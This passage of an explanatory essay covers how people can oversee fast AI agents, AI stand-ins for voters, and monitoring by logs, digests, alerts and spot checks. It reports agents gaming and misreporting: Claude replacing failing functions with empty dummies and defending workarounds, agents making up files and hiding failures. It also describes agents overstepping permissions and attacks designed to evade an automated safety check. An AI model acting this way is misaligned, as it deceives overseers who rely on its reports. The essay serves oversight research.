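In the study of organisations, the "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that people carry out without critical thought once they have accepted someone's authority. Current AI models have something similar, since they generally comply with any request that doesn't violate a safety rule or their standing instructions. A small misunderstanding can therefore pass down a chain of agents without any of them questioning it. For example, a buyer asks for a cheap bicycle that is safe in traffic, his agent asks a search agent for the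 lowest price, and the search agent asks an inspector to confirm that the bicycle folds. Each agent does what it was asked, and the buyer gets a bicycle with a cracked frame. If each handover kept his meaning intact 95% of the time, five handovers would keep it intact only 77% of the time.

People also have a zone of indifference, a range of requests they accept without scrutiny. After fifty sensible purchases, a buyer may approve the fifty-first without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people will keep nominal authority over decisions they no longer examine, and end up in a "moral crumple zone", blamed for outcomes they had little control over.

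Their main remedy is to add friction. An agent should learn to recognise requests that are allowed but ambiguous, and question them or ask a person. The screen where people approve decisions should require more from them, such as a written reason, when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Routine steps should go through without interruption, because people who get too many requests start approving them by habit.

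Other remedies deal with responsibility along the chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. Each agent also checks the work of the agent it hired, signs a report on it, and passes on only the permissions the smaller job needs. For transactions such as payments, Tomašev and colleagues want mandatory checks, because agents that compete on speed and price have a reason to skip them. They warn that without a guaranteed minimum, safety could become a luxury good.

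The signed reports show who did what, but if the first agent misunderstood the buyer, he can still get the wrong bicycle even though every signature is valid. Liability helps with losses that money can repair, provided that a company with assets is liable for the agent. The buyer gets the decision back only if the agents stop to ask him, and then the whole chain has to wait as long as a human takes to answer.

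### One purchase and a thousand a day

For a single purchase, the buyer can pass all three tests of agency fairly easily. He sets the aim in his brief, even if he leaves things out. He can follow what the agent does if it shows him its choice alongside two or three rejected offers. He can change course if the agent must send him an approval prompt before it pays. He might lose a bargain while he decides, but for one bicycle that is a small loss. The participants in Project Deal had no approval prompts, so they failed the third test as soon as the market opened. Few of them had much reason to mind, since only $100 was at stake and their employer had supplied it.

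A woman who owns three restaurants might have an agent that makes a thousand purchases a day, of vegetables, laundry, advertising and delivery slots. Reviewing each one for ten seconds would take her nearly three hours, and that isn't long enough to tell whether $31 is a good price for a crate of tomatoes. Approval prompts would soon push her into the zone of indifference, where she accepts them without question. She can still set the agent's aim, but only through general rules about suppliers, quality and spending.

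She could check 20 random purchases a day to see whether the agent follows those rules. If 2% of purchases are plainly wrong, a day's sample has a one-in-three chance of including one, and a week's sample has a 94% chance. But random checks won't reveal an agent that bargains slightly badly. If the average purchase costs $4 and the agent overpays by 20 cents, no single purchase looks wrong, yet over 1,000 purchases a day she loses $200, or $73,000 a year.

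A buyer who places many orders could detect a weak agent as Anthropic did, by comparing two agents on the same goods. If she gives a random tenth of her orders to a rival agent, she should be able to tell from a month of prices which one bargains better. Someone who buys a single bicycle has no such record to compare.

She can't return vegetables her agent has already bought, but she can change its rules for future orders. Her total loss would be the daily loss multiplied by the number of days she takes to notice it, or about $6,000 if the comparison takes a month. A daily spending limit enforced by her bank would cap the damage from a sudden failure. Neither the comparison nor the limit works for a purchase that binds her for years. Her agent should therefore ask her before signing a three-year oven lease, even if it fits the budget, because her monthly comparison would come too late to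 stop it.

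## AI models that answer in a person's place

An AI agent bargaining for one person can delay a deal until she answers. A vote among a thousand people is harder to delay, because some of them are always asleep, and if fast systems run it, it may be over before most of them hear of it. One proposal is to ask a model of each person instead. This stand-in, which researchers often call a digital twin, is an AI model that uses someone's interviews, survey answers or other records to predict how that person would answer a new question. Unlike an emulation, it does not model the person's brain. It should give the answer the person would give, even an unwise one, whereas a bargaining agent tries to get its owner a good deal.

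*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a system in which each citizen controls an AI agent, fitted to their preferences and habits, that could vote on their behalf. Someone with no time to consider a thousand questions a day would then have a say in all of them, provided the agent answers as that person would.

### Scoring a stand-in against the person

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, which began in the summer of 2024. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on social issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire on American attitudes, took a personality test and played five games for real money. The researchers gave each person's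 transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and asked it the same questions.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, and the researchers judged the model against that consistency. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and her stand-in matches 68 of the originals, its normalised score is 68 divided by 80, or 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% the study first reported for stand-ins built from interviews is a score of this kind, not the share of answers they got right.

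Park and colleagues have since repeated the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model of autumn 2026. The table converts the accuracy they measured on 150 survey questions into errors per 1,000 answers.

| Who or what answers | Answers in 1,000 that differ from the person's |
|---|---|
| A random guess | 650 |
| The sample's most common answer to each question | 407 |
| A model given only demographic facts, such as age and race | 396 |
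| A model given the interview | 306 |
| A model given the interview and other survey answers | 272 |
| The person, two weeks later | 205 |

The best of these stand-ins would get about 272 of 1,000 answers wrong. That is a third fewer than someone who always picked the most common answer, and only 67 more than the number of answers the person would change if asked again. The gap of 67 may understate the problem, because the person gave both versions of any answer she changed, while the stand-in may be wrong on matters she is sure about. Normalised scores also make weak predictions look strong, since always picking the most common answer scores 75%.

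A good stand-in may not need a long interview. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But no amount of self-description helped with the money games. The stand-ins predicted people's choices no better than assuming that everyone plays the average. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they value, which may be a poor guide to what they do when money or reputation is at stake. (Three of the authors have since founded a company that sells simulations of people, though the data collection came first.)

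### Tests on unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, using a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions. Stand-ins built from that data had earlier reached 72% accuracy, or 88% when normalised, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies and put the same questions to their stand-ins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

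Peng and colleagues scored accuracy by closeness, so a stand-in that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 gets 0.83. The stand-ins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who answer higher than others have stand-ins that do the same. The average correlation was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match, so the stand-ins' answers accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

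The stand-ins made systematic errors. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and relied heavily on demographic facts. They were more accurate for wealthier and more educated people and for political moderates. They also correctly answered factual questions that real people got wrong.

Park and colleagues' newer stand-ins do better on some of these points. Their answers matched those of the person they represented 73% of the time and those of a generic simulation 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' stand-ins were closer to the generic model than to the person. A better model may explain part of the difference, although Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and saw little improvement. The choice of questions probably matters more, because Park and colleagues gave their best stand-ins a person's answers to other questions from the same survey,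 while Peng and colleagues asked about things their dataset had hardly covered.

In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that AI stand-ins could reproduce the average result but gave little information about which people differed from it. Newer models and richer information did not reliably help. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which used personality questionnaires, found that a model can have a low average error by staying close to how people usually score.

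### Stand-ins in group decisions

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tested AI models as stand-ins for people in group discussions. The data came from groups of three to five people in Britain who each wrote an opinion on a contested political question. An AI mediator drafted a statement the group might agree on, each person wrote a critique, and the mediator revised the draft. The researchers trained models on critiques written by 1,828 participants, then had them write critiques on behalf of 462 others. Each model saw the question, the person's opinion and the draft.

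Jarrett and colleagues hold that a good representative leads the group to as good an outcome as the person would, even if it words things differently. AI models trained to stand in for group members did well by that standard. Replacing one member or the whole group with them reduced agreement with the final statements little or not at all, while untrained models clearly reduced it. But another AI model predicted these levels of agreement, and no participant judged the new statements.

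A second AI judge gave the statements similar ratings whichever model replaced a single member. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because the mediator tends to ignore critiques that stand apart from the rest. If so, a lone dissenter's stand-in could write almost anything and still pass a test based on outcomes, because the mediator would have ignored the dissenter too. The researchers say they built the models for simulation and do not advocate using them to replace human accountability.

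In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) deployed AI agents as stand-ins for users on a public website. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At regular intervals it joins debates, writes an opinion and ranks possible consensus statements, often without the user's knowledge. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.745 against 0.649 on a similarity scale, though only 33 opinions followed such an interview). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The researchers suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own default view.

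### Why shared errors don't cancel

Suppose 1,000 people would vote 520 to 480 for a proposal, but their AI stand-ins vote for them and get 272 votes wrong, the best figure in the table. This is only a rough guide, because the survey questions often had more than two answers. If 136 errors go each way, they cancel out and the proposal still wins 520 to 480. But if the model leans against the proposal and counts 166 supporters as opponents and only 106 opponents as supporters, the proposal loses 460 to 540 with the same number of errors.

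A larger vote doesn't fix this lean. Random errors tend to even out as a group grows, but the lean comes from a model that all the stand-ins share. Among 100,000 people, it would produce a defeat of 46,000 to 54,000.

AI stand-ins could realistically lean six points away from the people they represent. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) simulated polls with invented people based on census records and real survey data. Across 16 questions, the results differed from those of real surveys by 6.6 points on average. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. The simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump, a question that pollsters ask constantly, but missed by 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela. The report comes from Verasight, a company that surveys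 real people and so has a commercial interest in the result. But Peng and colleagues also found that their stand-ins' average answer differed significantly from the human average on 105 of 164 outcomes. They calculate that the stand-ins' average was about as accurate as the average of ten real people, so a group of 2,000 that needs a quick answer might do as well by phoning ten of its members.

Asking some real people can also reveal bias in the models' answers and correct for it. Wang and colleagues found that this can reduce the average error, though small samples often did not consistently improve precision. Asking people also means waiting for them to reply.

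Some of the stand-ins' biases would matter a great deal in a world with digital minds. Peng and colleagues' stand-ins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the people they represented, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A vote by stand-ins on whether software may screen job applicants would therefore be biased towards yes.

### Prediction and consent

Even a perfect prediction of a person's choice cannot replace their consent. If a man signs a petition in his sister's name, he has forged her signature, even if she would gladly have signed it. Her consent is an act that gives other people permission, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what she would do. Until she consents, she can refuse for any reason or none. Pew Research Center, which runs large opinion surveys, similarly says that a core point of polling is to ask real people, though it allows that AI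 may come to imitate their answers more accurately.

Surgeons operate on unconscious patients on the assumption that they would agree, because the patients can't answer and waiting would harm them. But when a vote ends overnight, people could have answered if the organisers had chosen to wait.

People can also consent to having a stand-in answer for them, as the woman selling her mother's flat consented to her lawyer acting for her. Such consent makes it legitimate for the stand-in to answer, but it doesn't make the answers their own, and they may not have foreseen the questions.

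Another objection is that people change their minds by discussing things. Low and colleagues note that a central argument for deliberation is that it changes people's preferences as well as counting them. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its swimming pool. Last year a resident told his stand-in's interviewer that the council wastes money, so the stand-in votes to close the pool. If he had gone to the meeting himself, he would have heard a neighbour explain that her recovery from a stroke depends on the pool, and he would have voted to keep it. The stand-in represents his earlier views correctly, but it also keeps him from the conversation that would have changed them. A better model might predict this change and vote to keep the pool, but he would then be paying for a pool he still wants to close, without having heard the reason to keep it.

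The case for AI stand-ins is strongest for people who would not otherwise take part. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on public spending. Artificial delegates that had learned the absent voters' habits produced results in line with full turnout. For those voters, a rough prediction may be better than no influence. But the same review describes an experiment in which people acted through programmed agents in a group game, and most said afterwards that they would prefer to play the game themselves. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that AI should help citizens express and understand views rather than speak on their behalf, which keeps the discussion among people but also limits it to human speed.

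### Updating, overruling and limiting a stand-in

Defenders of stand-ins can reply that the owner of an outdated model could update it, overrule it, or let it decide only minor matters.

How often a stand-in needs updating depends on what it predicts. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) found that models built from people's privacy habits in 2019 still worked well on 2023 data, but those built from 2014 habits did not. Attitudes lasted better than habits. Interests can expire much sooner. In *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), 13% of the interests the researchers tracked faded over time, and AI models often failed by acting on expired ones, such as shipping a car. A stand-in may therefore need its attitudes updated only once a year, but it should check the person's current plans each time they matter.

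A fast process makes this harder because the questions change faster, even though a person's views do not. Systems that think 1,000 times faster than people may be voting by morning on proposals that nobody had thought of the night before, and stand-ins do worst on new questions. Even a 24-minute interview would take nearly 17 days of the fast systems' own time.

People can overrule their agents only if they check what the agents have said. Habermolt lets users change anything their agent has written at any time, and emails them each week about one action to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised one. Correcting the agent's notes affects its later opinions, but not those it has already given in similar debates. In the vote where stand-ins defeated the proposal 460 to 540, the proposal would still lose 466 to 534 if 9% of the misrepresented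 people corrected their votes. For it to win, more than two-thirds of them would have to correct their votes before the result took effect.

A group could let its members' AI stand-ins decide overnight but wait two weeks before acting on the result. This gives people time to object, but if few do, nobody can tell whether the rest agreed or never read the notice. For a decision like closing a pool, a town needs answers from the residents themselves, even if only from a random sample.

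AI stand-ins could still decide minor matters, such as the colour of the changing rooms at a public pool. But if a stand-in decides what counts as minor, its errors affect which questions its owner sees. Small decisions can also add up. The council could close the pool without ever asking residents about closure, by having their stand-ins approve 25 separate cuts, each 4% of the original opening hours. If residents had to vote in person on any cut that took the total past 10%, they would vote on the third, while the pool was still open.

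## Coding agents and the people who must check their work

Few Habermolt users ever corrected what their agents had written, but nobody was paying them to check. Software developers are a fairer test of whether people can keep up with a fast system, because reviewing other people's code has long been part of their job and they can often undo a bad change with a single command. They also use AI agents heavily. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

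### The port of Bun

Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript software, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which rules out some common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and that one engineer oversaw the translation, which took 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first complete draft took about two days, and most of the remaining time went into making it work.

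Sumner would have had to read 1.7 lines a second without a break to get through 535,496 lines in eleven eight-hour days. If an engineer can carefully check 300 lines an hour, which is only a guess, checking them all would take about 223 working days, or most of a working year. The copies of Claude produced 690 million tokens before Sumner accepted the new version. Reading those at 238 words a minute would take roughly 18 working years.

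Sumner did much of his own work before the translation began. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, which he read over. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. Once the full translation started, two more copies of Claude reviewed every change. They saw only the change, without the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

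Bun also had a large set of automatic tests, written in a language that works with either version. They make nearly 1.4 million checks on one type of computer. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were running, and he read a lot of the new code side by side with the old. He merged the translation into the main code only when every test passed, and even then he didn't consider it ready for release.

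For most of the 11 days, Sumner watched the process and corrected it. When he asked Claude to get all the parts of the program to compile (translate into a form a computer can run), Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty dummies, which met the request but defeated its purpose. Claude had also begun to write long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within hours.

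The translation broke 19 things that had worked before, as far as Sumner knows, and his team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. One important step was inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of released versions, so the step silently stopped happening. A tired person comparing the two versions would probably have missed it too. Another mistake was easier to see. Claude had left in a placeholder number, marked as temporary in a comment, that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit some real projects hit.

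Sumner passes the three tests of agency rather well. He set the aim in detail, had several independent ways to check whether Claude was following it, and could discard the result any time before release. But the old version of Bun defined what the new one should do, and a new feature has no such reference. If an agent writes both the feature and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. The account also comes from an interested party, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner used one of Anthropic's unreleased models.

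### Where the work piles up

Most software teams work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer, and the company reached it after ten months.

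The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the number of lines per reviewer may have more than tripled. The company coped mainly by having AI do the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with... | At first | By the end |
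|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human reviewers did at least as much work as before, but there were many more pull requests to review. For every 100 at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number without one rose from about 61 to 245. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment doubled.

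The company seems to have suffered no immediate harm. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They studied one company that was unusually keen on AI, so the speed-up there is probably larger than average.

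Other evidence points the same way, though less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers at 224 organisations that work on AI wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, whether or not the changes showed signs of AI authorship. This suggests that they were paying less attention to all changes. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people accept agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, and that pull requests from four of the five agents it covered drew more comments than human ones. The faster acceptance may be because agents get smaller and better-defined tasks. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to acceptance.

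In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use to measure how much of the extra code written with AI reaches users. With all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately but total use didn't grow.

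The economists explain this as a weak-link problem, in which people's slower work holds back the result. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value near zero means that the two are like left and right shoes. A standard formula shows what 0.25 implies if, purely for illustration, both inputs count equally:

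output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. With both inputs at 1, output is 1. If AI work rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises to 1.24. If AI work rises to 1,000, output rises only to 1.26. Under these assumptions, nearly all the benefit of faster machines comes early, and after that a company can gain much more only by getting more human work done or by needing less of it. That gives it a strong reason to take people out of the process. Late in the study, the company that He and colleagues followed began approving some pull requests automatically.

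### Approval prompts

An agent can also ask its user for permission before each step. In principle, these prompts fully meet the third test of agency, because the person can stop every action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026, but the prompts led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

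Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve them too, so this rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for tasks. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

Anthropic tested the prompts in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research company. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, a second AI system that blocks risky actions, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it had let through, so requiring both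 to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but they were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real developers may do better. Anthropic also benefits when its agent works longer without interruption. Still, the setting alone probably doesn't explain a threefold drop within a session, and the drop matches what Tomašev and colleagues feared would happen to people who get too many requests.

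Experienced users seem to supervise coding agents more loosely instead of approving each step. New users let Claude Code run without approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, as The Decoder reports from Anthropic's data. People who had stopped watching would not interrupt more often. They may find it easier to watch for trouble than to approve each step, though the figures don't measure how much trouble they miss.

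Information theory can be used to compare approval prompts with plans. An answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and less if one is nearly certain. An answer to a prompt that is "yes" 97% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, while a decision on a plan, which is "no" 39% of the time, carries about 0.96 bits, five times as much. A hundred approval prompts therefore let a person steer an agent about as much as twenty plans do, and they take up far more attention. The calculation doesn't measure whether the answers are right, but it suggests that people should use their few decisions where they might say no.

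Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents also makes people worse at supervising. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), which holds that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Users have to judge the agent's steps while pursuing their own goals. Experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, but the agent may not follow it.

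Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards smooth accounts over correct ones. They do not show that this has happened.

The alternative to prompts is often what users call "babysitting". For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. One user complained that watching the agent made a job take several times longer than doing it alone. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 types, such as overstepping permission, misreporting what the agent had done, and using up time without making progress, and then asked 73 experienced users about them.

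Users judged the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a type of failure also judged it easier to notice than those who hadn't. Experience may teach people what to look for, or people who notice a failure more easily may be more likely to report having had it, since anyone who overlooked it would say they never had. These are users' opinions, and the study did not measure how often they noticed failures.

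### Remedies and their costs

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to support human oversight, nearly all of which take time. A reviewer could write down their own view of the problem before seeing the agent's answer, which guards against simply agreeing with it. If that takes five minutes per decision, a dozen decisions would take an hour and two hundred would take nearly 17 hours. An agent could finish a sensible unit of work and present all the changes together, which reduces interruptions but lets it go further before anyone looks. Developers could also do some of their work without AI to keep up their skills, and take turns at supervising.

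Employers could plant known errors in an agent's work, as in Anthropic's experiment, to measure how well reviewers catch them. But managers can also use the results to judge staff, and people who know they are being measured may focus on improving their scores. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note early evidence that users like systems less when the design stops them from relying too heavily on the AI.

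Anthropic's remedy was to hand routine approvals to its automated check. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the person. The check saves people's attention for unusual moments, but it misses some dangers, and the person who takes over has had less practice at judging commands. In tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the check missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

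### Europe's duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including by spotting anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and overriding or reversing what the system does. But most of the Act's duties depend on the high-risk label, which covers safety components of certain regulated products, and uses in eight listed areas such as justice and access to education. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The oversight duty would probably cover an agent that decides who gets a university place, but not one that writes code for a video game.

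The duty is also not yet in force, because EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

A company could satisfy a loose reading of the duty by giving people a button to refuse an agent's actions, even if nobody uses it well. All 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study could have refused the dangerous command, but 910 approved it. If a regulator counts such people as overseers, the law puts them in a moral crumple zone and does little for anyone the agent harms. A stricter regulator could ask companies to plant serious errors and show how often their overseers catch them.

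### Logs, dashboards, digests and alerts

People who can't follow each step of an agent's work have to rely on a summary. Suppose an agent works for eight hours overnight. At the ordinary speed of Claude Opus 5, about 2,400 words a minute, it could write 1.1 million words. If the leader of the software team has five minutes to check the work in the morning, she can read about 1,200 words, so her summary can be only about a thousandth as long as the agent's output.

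A log records everything the agent did, but a reviewer can use it only if she already has a question to look up. Logs can also be expensive. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Keeping every step of reasoning and every exchange between agents would cost too much to be practical, and the records are scattered among companies that don't share them.

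A dashboard takes seconds to read, but it shows only a few numbers that someone chose in advance. The company that He and colleagues studied tracked accepted pull requests per engineer. This metric correctly showed that accepted pull requests had doubled, but not that people had stopped reviewing almost a third of the changes.

A written digest can include things nobody foresaw, because an AI model decides what matters. But an agent that writes the digest of its own work may leave out what went wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures from their users, for instance by making up files or using unsupported results. They suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the raw log to find discrepancies. A second AI could do much of that.

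Alerts from a second AI save a human reviewer the most time, because she reads nothing until something looks wrong, but many of the alerts can be false. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful, and the second AI catches 89% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. It then raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which nine are real. At two minutes each, checking them is full-time work for more than four people. Approval fatigue is very likely under those conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security centres, who do similar work, suffer from burnout.

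Companies can monitor agents with fewer resources if they check more closely where more is at stake. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend detailed records for an agent that checks loan applications, and much lighter ones for an agent that summarises meetings. Anthropic cut one safety filter's share of computing from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the first check flagged. This saves computing, but someone still has to read the final alerts.

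### Faster reading and brain implants

A brain implant that sent the log's words straight to the brain would not help people take them in faster if the limit is how fast people understand language, as Brysbaert's evidence suggests. An implant might help someone answer an approval prompt faster, but clicking "approve" already takes less than a second, and the testers who missed the dangerous commands had not run out of time to click.

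An implant would have to speed up understanding itself, and nobody knows how to build one that does. Even a person reading ten times faster than normal would keep up with only one agent running at the ordinary speed of Claude Opus 5. Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude at once, and adding copies is much easier than adding implants.

### What spot checks can find

A team that can't read everything can still check a random sample, as the restaurant owner could with her agent's purchases. If 1% of an agent's changes are faulty, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty change. The total number of changes hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than 300. If the agent worked a hundred times faster, its supervisor would still need only 300 checks for the same chance of including a faulty one, which would take five hours at a minute each. Very few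 other ways of supervising a fast system keep the human's workload the same as the system speeds up.

The calculation assumes that the supervisor recognises every fault she sees, but the quality of her checks matters as much as their number. If she recognised only 13.6% of faults, as in Anthropic's experiment, her 300 checks would reveal a problem only about a third of the time. She would probably do better than that, because she would be examining a few cases on purpose instead of clicking through interruptions.

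A small random sample will almost never catch a rare disaster. If one of a million actions is catastrophic, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, she would need to check 950,000 actions, which would take about eight working years at a minute each. Some harms are like this. A single break-in can do lasting damage, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Even if she found such an event in a sample, it would already be over.

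Sampling therefore suits recurring problems, such as careless code, that she can correct later. To prevent single disasters, she needs limits that work without her review, such as denying the agent access to the live customer database. She can also ask a second AI to pick out the 300 riskiest actions for her to check. That works if the AI judges risk well, but it should not replace the random sample, because an agent that has learned which actions attract attention could confine its mistakes to the others.

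### Whether a summariser is a delegate

A summariser seems to leave the person in charge, because it takes no action in the world and she still makes every decision. But she can decide only about things she has heard of. Suppose her overnight agent can't get one test to pass and deletes it. The morning digest reports that all tests pass, which is true. Had it mentioned the deletion, she would have restored the test before breakfast. The system that wrote the digest never touched the code, yet its choice of words settled what happened to it. (Sumner seems to have had this kind of thing in mind when he checked that his tests were running.)

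In that sense, the person has delegated her attention to the summariser. The three tests of agency apply to it as they do to an agent that buys bicycles. She sets its aim if she has told it what she wants to hear about, instead of accepting its maker's idea of what is important. She can find out whether it follows that aim only if she sometimes looks at the log herself. She can change course in time only if it reports urgent matters at once instead of at nine the next morning.

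A bad summariser is harder to notice than a bad buying agent. A good summary can reveal that a buying agent overpaid, but if a summariser leaves something out, later summaries from the same system probably will too. Using a separate AI helps, and Sumner's reviewers caught many errors because they didn't share the author's reasoning. But they were all copies of Claude and still missed 19 mistakes, so a summariser built on the same model as the agent may well miss the same things the agent does.

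The claim is weaker where the summariser has little to decide. A rule such as "list every file the agent deleted" leaves almost no room for judgment, and software can follow it without any AI, so the team leader delegates very little by using it. She could use rules like this for the events she already knows to fear, and a written digest for the rest. The summariser would still decide what to report about events she didn't foresee, which is where she most needs its judgment and is least able to assess it. Comparing twenty random pages of the log with the digests each week would give her some evidence of their quality beyond the digests themselves.

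## Running a copy of a human brain at higher speed

Uploading would run a copy of a person's brain at higher speed, whereas delegates, summaries and spot checks try to make better use of a brain at its ordinary speed. If a team leader has time to read only a thousandth of what her agent writes overnight, a faster copy of her could read more of it and object sooner.

### The proposal

Isaak Freeman proposes uploading people if they can't keep up with digital minds as biological humans. According to the Synthetic Neurobiology Group's profile *Isaak Freeman*, he was interested in detailed computer models of small animals' nerve circuits while at MIT, and then founded a company. In April 2026 he estimated that emulating a human would take about 50,000 H100s (Nvidia chips widely used for AI), plus $10 billion and less than ten years. The start-up Eon, which scans mouse brains, has a similar aim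 and calls its pitch *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*.

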